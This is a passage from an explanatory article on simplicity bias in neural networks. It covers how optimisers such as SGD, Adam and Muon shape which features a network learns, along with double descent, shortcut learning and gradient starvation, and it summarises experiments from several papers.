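| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| SGD, well-tuned | 0.0 points |

The well-tuned version of SGD used a learning rate 100 times as high, altered copies of the training pictures, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. It reached 94.2% accuracy whatever the initial scale. Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the architecture's bias after training has filtered it.

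This is a serious problem for any account that equates the trained network's bias with that of the random network it started as. At a low learning rate, networks that fit the data still differed in how well they predicted, and where training started made a large difference. Architecture could still have a broader role, since every network in the comparison had the same one. Das and colleagues also measured accuracy, not complexity, so the networks that predicted badly may not have learned more complicated functions.

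### Adam and the bent boundary

If the bias came only from architecture and volume, changing the optimiser should hardly matter. Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks relied entirely on the simplest of several perfectly predictive features, and that this persisted across optimisers, architectures and activation functions. Later studies have found larger differences between optimisers.

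Adam is the usual optimiser for many kinds of network. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights move by similar amounts even if their gradients differ greatly in size. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 4 and 0.01. Gradient descent moves the first 400 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally far. This removes much of the head start that a strong feature has under gradient descent.

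*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a small artificial problem modelled on the slab data of Shah and colleagues. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below. A vertical line, which depends only on horizontal position, separates the classes fairly well. The best boundary is bent, because vertical position also helps distinguish the classes.

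They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, which produces the straight line. Their theorem about Adam covers a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient. Neurons trained with this version settle in three directions, and the boundary bends. With the cluster positions from one of their simulations, the straight line misclassifies about 0.6% of examples and the bent boundary they analyse misclassifies less than 0.1%. Using the second feature therefore improves prediction even without a distribution shift.

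Vasudeva and colleagues also report that Adam gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets with shortcuts. They note that a preference for simple functions can help when new examples resemble the training data, and they do not claim that Adam is always better.

### Muon and equal speeds

Muon evens out the speed of learning more than Adam does. Developers have adopted it for language models such as DeepSeek-V4 because it trains networks quickly. Most of a network's weights are arranged in matrices, or tables of numbers, and so are their gradients. Muon splits each gradient matrix into components, as in the analysis of deep linear networks, and makes them all approximately the same size before changing the weights.

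Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified version called Spectral GD, which makes the sizes exactly equal and leaves out momentum (the carrying over of earlier gradients). In a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights, the size of component $k$ at time $t$ is then

$$\min(t^2,\ s_k)$$

All components grow along the same curve, and each stops when it reaches its own strength, so the time needed is proportional to $\sqrt{s_k}$ instead of $1/s_k$. The table gives relative times, with the faster component in each row set to 1.

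| Method | Component of strength 4 | Component of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 4 |
| Spectral GD | 2 | 1 |

Spectral GD finishes learning the weaker component first because that component has less distance to cover. Both rows use the same network and data, so the order in which a linear network learns its components must depend on the optimiser.

### The digit and the pixel

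To see whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits. They added a bright pixel to each training picture, at a location reserved for its digit, so the network could classify these pictures perfectly using either the digit's shape or the pixel's location. They then tested it on ordinary digits without the pixel, and on pictures with the pixel at a different digit's location.

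The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much of its training, while the one trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier. On pictures where the two features disagreed, the SGD network ended up following the digit more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both features could still be read from the last hidden layer of both networks, so the optimiser changed how much each feature influenced the network's answers, not whether the network detected it.

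Dragutinović and colleagues compared the highest accuracy on ordinary digits that each network reached during training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. This fits the theory, because gradient descent learns the stronger feature first. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so gradient descent learns the digit early. When the pixel is bright enough to be the stronger feature, gradient descent learns the pixel first, while Muon learns both at the same speed and so is more likely to learn the digit.

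The same reversal appeared when only 95% or 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, although the researchers could then see it only on pictures with conflicting features. Adam could also do worse than SGD. This limits what we can conclude from the results on Waterbirds, where the background may be the stronger feature.

The comparison of highest accuracies is an imperfect guide to practice, because to stop training at the best moment, someone would need pictures without the pixel, or at least a way to recognise that the pixel is a shortcut. This objection applies less to the final accuracies on conflicting pictures, which also differ between the optimisers.

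Availability must therefore depend partly on the optimiser. The faint pixel is less available to a network trained with SGD than to the same network trained with Muon.

### Shared structure in the routing task

The pixel experiment concerns a choice between two features. Dragutinović and colleagues also asked whether learning everything at once makes a network miss what several tasks have in common.

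The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, as a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each kind of input represented the numbers 1 to 4 by its own set of four vectors, and the correct output for each number was always the same vector. Each kind of input and output had its own layer, but all signals passed through one shared layer of 64 by 64 weights. During training, each kind of input appeared with only two kinds of output, so the network saw 14 of the 49 combinations. It was then tested on the other 35.

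The networks trained with SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for combinations that were not in the training data, while the Spectral GD network mostly did not. The shared layer used about four directions after SGD, one for each number, and many more after Spectral GD, which suggests that the Spectral GD network had memorised the combinations separately.

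Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by how many combinations each representation serves. A representation shared by all the combinations receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than one that serves a single combination. Spectral GD makes both grow at the same speed, which removes this advantage. In this case the weaker components let the network fit the training data without finding the common rule, rather than adding useful information.

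A similar experiment used full Muon and a small Transformer, which had to continue sequences of numbers around a circle of eight. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards, but only 1 and 3 backwards. The network trained with SGD learned to take steps of 2 backwards, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. However, SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the loss to cross-entropy, added normalisation, or put ordinary layers between the attention layers. Language models normally have all three, so the experiment is poor evidence that Muon makes them generalise worse. The researchers also point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD.

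### Gradient descent's share of the bias

Untrained ReLU networks already tend to compute smooth or compressible functions, so this bias does not require gradient descent. Gradient descent produces a different tendency, which is to learn strong features long before weak ones and to miss the weak ones if training ends early. Researchers can weaken or reverse this order by changing only the optimiser, so it cannot come entirely from the network.

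The two preferences often coincide, since a feature that is simple for the architecture tends to be strong too. Shah and colleagues might have seen so little effect from the optimiser because their features differed in how many cuts a boundary needed, and an optimiser that evens out learning speeds does not make a feature that needs four cuts any easier to represent. The pixel experiment instead varied brightness, which changes a feature's strength but not the number of cuts.

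Gradients can also make learning harder by providing too little information to find a function that a small network can compute. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, consider the parity of $k$ unknown bits among $D$. If the relevant bits are known, a network needs a number of units proportional to $k$, however large $D$ is. To discover those bits from slightly noisy gradients, it must start with a much more varied set of units, and for any fixed $k$ above 2 the required variety grows as a power of $D$.

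## Evidence that the preference for simple functions improves prediction

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks were flexible enough to fit these labels perfectly, although nothing in the labels could help with new pictures. Networks of the same kind predict well when they train on true labels, so something other than a lack of flexibility must keep them from overfitting.

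*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, considers Boolean functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. If a network trains on 64 of them, $2^{64}$ functions (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) fit the training data perfectly, because each of the other 64 outputs can be either 0 or 1. Nearly all of these functions get about half of the remaining outputs wrong. A learner that picked one at random would therefore do no better than guessing, but networks often do much better.

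### A soft preference instead of a small model

The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to use a model too small to fit the noise. Wilson argues that a large model with a soft preference for simple functions avoids it better. He fitted three polynomials to three artificial problems of different complexity: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of the term. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the others on every problem and with every amount of training data. It roughly matched the degree-2 polynomial when there were few observations and the unpenalised degree-15 polynomial when there were many.

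A penalised polynomial of degree 150 can also fit pure noise perfectly, yet it gives reasonable curves when the data have a pattern. The ability to memorise is therefore not unique to neural networks, and it doesn't imply that a method will predict badly.

Wilson finds the same advantage of soft preferences over restrictions in work by Finzi and colleagues on symmetry. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties, and a designer can build this fact into a network as a strict rule or as a preference. The preference worked as well as the rule on molecules, and much better on data with only an approximate symmetry or none.

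The inequality that Wilson quotes gives better guarantees to functions with more prior weight, which helps explain why memorising random labels and learning true ones can have such different results. If the prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe a function, one can use the size of the network's compressed file in place of its prior weight. With 50,000 training pictures, a network that compressed to 1,000 bytes (an invented figure) would have a long-run error at most 24 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

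A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed that far. Anyone who had the pictures could run the network and read off the labels, so the file must contain at least as much information as the labels do, which is about 166,000 bits for 50,000 random choices among ten classes. The inequality then permits a difference of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Neither calculation uses the number of weights. Wilson notes that researchers have obtained useful guarantees of this kind for models with billions of weights, although these are upper limits and don't explain why training finds compressible functions.

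### What double descent changes

In the textbook account of bias and variance, test error falls and then rises as a model grows, as it did for the polynomials that Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted to London's temperatures. In double descent, test error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further.

Linear regression is simple enough to show why. Suppose there are $n = 100$ training examples and $p$ weights, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise in the labels also has variance 1. When several settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, we use the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. The part of the expected test error that comes from noise in the training labels is then exactly $p/(n-p-1)$ when $p < n-1$ and $n/(p-n-1)$ when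 $p > n+1$.

| Number of weights | Test error caused by noise in the training labels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With exactly 100 weights, only one setting fits all 100 examples, and it often needs very large weights to reproduce the noise as well as the pattern. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings fit the data, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over many features, where it hardly affects new predictions.

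Error still divides into bias, variance and noise in this example, but variance does not keep rising with the number of weights. Large models can also have more bias here. If all 1,000 features matter equally, the smallest weights that fit 100 examples capture on average only a tenth of the true pattern. The very large model predicts well only if most of the pattern lies in the directions favoured by the preference for small weights.

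That is why researchers connect the second descent with inductive bias. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes it to "well-chosen inductive biases" in models with more weights than they need, while *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* more cautiously reports this explanation as something people believe. Belkin and colleagues found that the curve can have more than two descents, with any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the learner's biases interact.

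Wilson shows double descent in a ResNet and in a linear model with random features. In both, the second fall in test error closely tracks a fall in effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. By this measure, the larger models are simpler than those at the peak in test error.

### Changing the strength of the prior

These arguments show that a preference for simple functions could explain why networks predict well, but testing this explanation requires changing the preference and seeing whether prediction changes too. Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier work, including Valle-Pérez's study of random networks, could not do this because ReLU networks have nearly the same preference however one draws their random weights. Some other property of the networks might therefore have been responsible for their good predictions.

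They used tanh networks instead, in which the preference weakens as the initial weights get larger. Their main network had ten layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs. They drew its weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1 and 8, and measured the prior $P(f)$ by counting how often each function came up in 100 million draws. They measured a function's complexity $K(f)$ by how well its truth table compressed. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior followed approximately

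$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

so each extra bit of complexity halved a function's probability.

The rate of one half per bit matters because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. Each extra bit halves the probability of each function but doubles the number of functions, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely overall. If the prior falls more slowly, as $2^{-\alpha K}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, higher levels of complexity are more likely overall.

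| Strength of the preference ($\alpha$) | Functions with $K = 120$ as a group, compared with those with $K = 20$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equally likely |
| 0.8 | About a million times as likely |
| 0 (no preference) | About $10^{30}$ times as likely |

Even a very strong preference for simple functions may therefore not make a network produce mostly simple ones. Mingard and colleagues estimate that when the standard deviation was 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The network still produced mostly complex functions because there were so many more of them.

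They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. When the target was simple, the network with the strong preference made far fewer errors on the test inputs. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. The network with the strong preference usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the one with the weak preference usually learned a more complex one.

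The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally badly on average across all possible targets, so a strong preference for simple functions improves prediction only if the targets people care about tend to be simple.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared the soft preference directly with a small model. They set an upper limit on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. All of them predicted best when the limit matched the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, a learner with no preference for simple functions made steadily more errors, but the strongly biased network hardly got worse. It could have learned complex functions but rarely did, so nobody needed to know the target's complexity in advance.

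Initial weights can affect training in ways unrelated to simplicity, so the prior might not have caused the difference. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 64$, this is about 1 in 850. They multiplied this probability by the prior measured before training, and the result closely matched the complexity of the functions the networks learned.

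The pattern also held for images. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and more layers made tanh networks less accurate on new images. On MNIST, the researchers checked that larger initial weights also made complex functions more likely before training. When they gave a quarter or half of the MNIST training images wrong labels, which makes the target function more complex, the networks with a strong preference for simple functions lost part of their advantage.

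Das and colleagues found that well-tuned training removed the effect of the initial scale, which limits how far this result generalizes. Mingard and colleagues say that they explain why flexible networks predict well at all, but not how better training improves them further. They also could not make the preference much stronger than normal, so their experiments can't show at what point it would become too strong.

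### Tasks that suit a more complex prior

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated how strong the preference for simple functions should be for each task. Teney's group had already found that a network's activation function largely controls this preference, so they searched for the activation function that gave the best predictions on each dataset.

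They described an activation function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, which allows almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the 50 values to lower the error on examples the network had not trained on. Each round began with new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the activation function would also work in later networks.

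On four standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles the widely used activation function GeLU. When it started from zero, it found unfamiliar wave-like functions that worked about as well. Researchers seem to have already found, by trial and error, a good preference for classifying images.

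On the same pictures and classes, the search helped much more when the networks had to predict the class as a number. For MNIST, the output for a picture of a 7 should be close to 7. A handwritten 1 can look much like a 7, but the right outputs are 6 apart, so the function has to change steeply between similar pictures. The learned activation functions were more irregular on this task, and the trained networks were more complex. Accuracy rose with complexity here but not on ordinary classification. A preference for simple functions can therefore suit one task and not another, even when the inputs are the same.

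Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tables of data, such as records with a date, a price and a category in each row. Teney and colleagues suggest that this is because a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, which rarely happens with pictures. On 16 such datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap. Networks with a separate learned function for each column did best and sometimes beat the trees.

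Extra tuning alone can't explain why the search helped, since the same tuning hardly helped with ordinary image classification. But the best level of complexity differed from table to table, and on some tables low complexity was best and ReLU networks did quite well. For one set of pictures, ReLU networks and networks with learned functions had different accuracy at the same measured complexity, so the search must also have improved something that the measure doesn't capture.

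### Differences among image tasks

Teney and colleagues used small networks for their image experiments. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang and colleagues changed the strength of the preference for simple functions in versions of CLIP. For versions built on ResNets, they replaced ReLU with a function that is identical to ReLU at $\beta = 1$ and becomes smoother as $\beta$ decreases. In a ResNet-50 trained further on CIFAR-10, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the network's sensitivity to low image frequencies, relative to high ones, from 1.59 to 2.42.

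The table gives their results for ResNet-50. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. Its score combines how many animals of each species the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

| Test | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 0.8$ | $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets, average accuracy | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
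| iWildCam, average score | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 with snow, blur and similar damage | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (PGD) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger preference for simple functions helped on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and most of the useful information is probably coarse. A smaller change worked better on iWildCam, perhaps because telling animals apart takes finer detail. A stronger preference reduced accuracy by almost 15 points on pictures altered by PGD, a method that searches for tiny changes that make the network give a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues connect this with an earlier argument that resisting such attacks takes a more complicated boundary between classes.

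The best strength for this preference also depended on the model. A Transformer-based version of CLIP was already less sensitive to high image frequencies than the ResNets. On iWildCam, it did best when the researchers weakened its preference, while the ResNets did best with theirs strengthened.

Apart from the effect on PGD, most of these differences are one or two points, and they are largest when one picks the best setting after seeing the scores. The measure of simplicity is also indirect. The results suggest that no single strength suits every image task, but they are weaker evidence about which strength a particular task needs.

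### Noisy inputs

If simplicity helps by reducing variance, it should help most when the data are noisy. One reason to expect this is that noise in the input changes the output of a low-sensitivity function less often. If each bit of the input flips with probability $p$, the chance that the output changes is at most $p$ times the function's sensitivity, summed over the bits. With $p = 5\%$, this limit is 9.4% for the majority of five bits and 25% for their parity.

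That argument concerns noise after training. Peters and colleagues studied the harder case of noisy training inputs and clean test inputs. They generated strings of bits, computed each label from the original string, then flipped some of the bits before giving the string to the network. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, which have a weaker preference for simple functions.

In one set of tasks, the label was the majority of three or five relevant bits out of 20 to 50. With 2,000 training examples and moderate noise, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest possible accuracy. Transformers also did better on the parity of four bits out of 20. Both types of network often failed, but among models that did about equally well without noise, only Transformers could learn the parity from noisy inputs.

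Transformers usually failed on functions made by filling in the truth table of a few relevant bits at random. They predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible but gave wrong answers on clean ones, because noise can change which function predicts best. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. When the network receives three ones, the original bits were all ones only 42% of the time ($0.75^3$), so the most accurate answer is 0. The same is true for every other string, so the best function on noisy strings is "always 0", which is wrong on one in eight clean strings.

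Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the true function is also the best predictor on noisy inputs. With a 10% chance of flipping each bit, the parity of four noisy bits still matches the true parity 70% of the time, while a function that ignores any of the four does no better than guessing. For random functions, Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor on noisy strings is typically less sensitive than the true function and rarely more so. A preference for simple functions then pulls the network further from the truth. LSTMs also failed on these functions, for other reasons, so a weaker preference was not enough to solve the problem.

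Paren found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses when comparing Transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of fully connected layers. The label was the parity of half the bits in a string, and the network had to learn which bits those were.

When the labels had no errors, both MLPs and Transformers could learn the parity for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, and then label new strings correctly. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data equally well, so the inductive bias clearly improved prediction here. When the labels had errors, the MLPs often memorised the training examples and predicted badly, while the Transformers were more likely to find the parity. But the Transformers had more trouble with long strings, even when the feature predicted the label perfectly. MLPs learned such features much better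 with more data.

In another test, Paren gave the networks five short parities that were each right 60% of the time and one longer parity that was always right. A vote among the five short parities would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the Transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the longer parity when it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was impossible, the MLPs improved and the Transformers often got worse.

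The Transformers also differed from the MLPs in ways that have little to do with simplicity. They had about 35 times as many weights and a lower learning rate, and Paren trained them with dropout and weight decay. Both methods discourage overfitting, so they may explain some of the Transformers' resistance to noise.

### Why smaller datasets sometimes did better

Paren's most surprising result is that Transformers could do better with less data. The table gives their accuracy on a parity in 18-bit strings, without errors, when every network trained for at most 10,000 steps.

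| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The networks in the first and last rows both did badly on new examples, for opposite reasons. With 2,400 examples, the network overfitted, meaning it fitted the training data but failed on everything else. With 80,000, it had not yet learned even the training data when training stopped. A problem with generalisation would appear as a gap between the two columns, and the last row has hardly any.

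Each step uses 256 examples, so 10,000 steps go through a set of 8,000 examples about 320 times but a set of 80,000 only 32 times. Paren therefore also trained networks with the number of steps proportional to the amount of data. With 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the Transformer got every training example and every new example right. The larger dataset was better when the network trained on it for long enough, so the smaller dataset's advantage is a case of saving effort.

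Repetition doesn't fully explain the slower learning on larger training sets. For strings of 22 bits, Paren compared 24,000 examples with 240,000 and gave the larger set ten times as many steps, so that the network trained on each example equally often. With the larger set, training accuracy was still lower (77.1% compared with 90.4%), but accuracy on new examples was higher (70.2% compared with 59.7%).

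Paren suggests that more varied data may make it harder for the gradient to pick out the relevant bits, but did not test this. A practical remedy is to train on less data at first. With 80,000 examples and a limited number of training steps, the best schedule Paren tried used a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training and all of it for the rest.

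## Evidence that networks ignore better features and learn shortcuts

A preference for simple functions can do harm when the simplest feature is not the best one. To test this, researchers need data in which they know how simple and how predictive each feature is. They rarely know this for photographs, so Shah and colleagues built their own datasets in 2020.

### One simple feature among fifty

Each example in their main synthetic dataset has 50 features. One is linear, and the other 49 are 5-slab features, which need four cuts instead of one. Every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. A second dataset has one 5-slab feature and 49 features with 7 slabs, so its simplest feature is not linear.

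They also made an image version by joining two pictures, one above the other. In one class, a handwritten 0 appears above an automobile from CIFAR-10, and in the other, a handwritten 1 above a truck. The digit is enough to classify every picture, and the vehicle is nearly enough, since a network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. This breaks the link between that feature and the label without changing anything else. The network's performance falls to chance if it relies only on that feature and stays the same if it ignores it. The scores in the table measure how well the networks' outputs separate the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

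| Data | Networks tested | Score with the simplest feature randomised | Score with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 5-slab features | Six, of three types | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab feature, 49 7-slab features | Six, of three types | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit joined to a vehicle | Four large image networks | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature. Even their confidence hardly changed when the other features were random, so a 0 above a truck got about the same output as a 0 above an automobile. Monitoring a network's confidence would therefore not reveal that half of the evidence contradicted its answer.

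The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. Adding more slab features didn't make the networks use them. A network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored 249 slab features in favour of one linear feature.

They also proved a version of this result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One of the $d$ inputs is a linear feature, one is a 3-slab feature and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 100 times as large for 10,000 inputs. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values.

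Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to fool. An attacker only has to alter that feature, whereas fooling a classifier that averages all 50 features requires altering many of them. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most inputs. On the main dataset, 99.6% of this change fell on the linear feature, and different types of network were vulnerable to essentially the same change.

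The result depended partly on the network's initial weights. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using slabs and trained it further on data with a linear feature. It still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they averaged its weights with random ones before this further training, it ended up using only the linear feature.

Networks don't always ignore the better feature completely. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds still used the birds to some extent, and Vasudeva and colleagues later found that networks trained with Adam could learn a second feature that those trained with gradient descent missed. Morwani and colleagues point out that the demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments show that networks can ignore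 good features entirely, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

### Lower accuracy without a distribution shift

In those experiments, the simplest feature already predicted the label perfectly, so the neglected features would not have improved accuracy on new examples from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made this linear feature imperfect by placing 10% of the examples in a narrow band around zero, where it carries no information about the label. The best rule using only that feature gets half of these examples right, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each of which still predicted the label perfectly.

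Six networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new examples. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%, so they were still not using the slabs. Yet networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Adding the linear feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, even though the feature was informative. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network and reported the best.

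Most of the networks got more than 99% of the training examples right, although the linear feature can explain at most about 95%. They had evidently memorised most of the rest instead of learning a slab that would have explained every example.

An ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks, did not help when every network learned the same weaker feature. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets. The first had only 5-slab features and too few examples for networks to learn them well. Single networks reached about 75% accuracy, and combining ten of them added about 20 points because they had learned different slabs. The second had a linear feature that was right at most 75% of the time and 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. Every network learned the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten was no better than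 one network.

They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on examples altered to mislead it. The data had ten 5-slab features that small changes could disrupt and ten 7-slab features that were harder to disrupt. Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but only by making them rely on several 5-slabs. When the attacks were too strong for the 5-slabs to suffice, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

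Shah and colleagues report that networks also ignored the vehicles after adversarial training on the joined images. However, the accuracies in their table when the vehicles are randomised are close to 50%, which would mean that the networks did depend on the vehicles. That column is probably mislabelled, so the synthetic data are more reliable evidence.

### Gradient starvation

Networks may neglect predictive features because they stop receiving useful error signals once a single feature fits the labels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general account of why networks miss predictive features.

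Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the loss on an example is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-m}\big), \qquad m = y\,f(x)$$

where $m$ is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.1 at $m = 2.2$ and 0.001 at $m = 6.9$. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore has almost no further effect on the weights, whichever feature made the network confident.

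Suppose a linear model has two features that always agree with the label, a strong one that is $+3$ or $-3$ and a weak one that is $+1$ or $-1$. Both weights start at zero. The gradient for the strong feature's weight is always three times the gradient for the weak feature's weight, so the strong feature's weight stays three times as large. The strong feature's values are also three times as large, so it always supplies nine tenths of $m$. The table compares this model with one that has only the weak feature, where time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

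| Training time | Error signal, both features | Weak feature's share of $m$, both features | Error signal, weak feature alone | $m$, weak feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

At time 100, the weak feature contributes 0.69 to the output, but it would have contributed 4.57 on its own. The strong feature contributes 6.2. If the two later point to different answers, the strong one determines the output every time, even though the weak one was equally reliable throughout training.

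Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In the example, raising the strong feature's values from 3 to 5 reduces the weak feature's contribution at time 100 from 0.69 to 0.30. They prove that starvation occurs in a very wide network with a fixed kernel, cross-entropy loss and weight decay if two features differ in strength and some examples contain both.

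One experiment used points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used horizontal position and mostly ignored vertical position. The task was easier, but the boundary was worse because it passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

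Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

The penalty discourages large outputs, so the strong feature can't keep growing. With it, the network learned the curved boundary even after the crescents were moved apart.

The penalty would not help in the numerical example. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it stops $m$ from growing beyond about 1.6, but the strong feature still supplies nine tenths of $m$. Because the two features agree on every example, the two gradients keep the same ratio whatever the loss is. Training can separate the features only if they differ on some examples.

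Pezeshki and colleagues also note that gradient starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature is equally reliable in the test data, failing to learn weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Availability against predictivity

Shah and colleagues varied the number of cuts a feature needs, which leaves open whether a network would also neglect a better feature that is just as simple but less prominent. Hermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the two-feature data described earlier. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut agreed at most that often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number.

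A network should rely partly on the shortcut in such data, because two imperfect and correlated features can be more informative together than either is alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier. They gave both the same grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how closely the answers followed each feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut, relative to the core feature, minus the same quantity for the best classifier. It is zero for a network that weights the two features correctly.

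When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. Many experiments used a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. On these data, networks with more layers had a larger bias toward the shortcut.

Linear models, by contrast, were nearly unbiased, while a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear bias. The linear model in the numerical example above was biased because both features were perfect, so many combinations of weights could fit the data, and the path of training determined which one the model learned. When neither feature is perfect, a linear model usually has one best combination of weights, and it can compensate for a feature's small values by giving it a larger weight.

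Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about neural tangent kernels, according to which availability has an effect in two-layer ReLU networks but not in linear networks. The proof relies on approximations, including the assumption that examples of the same kind differ very little.

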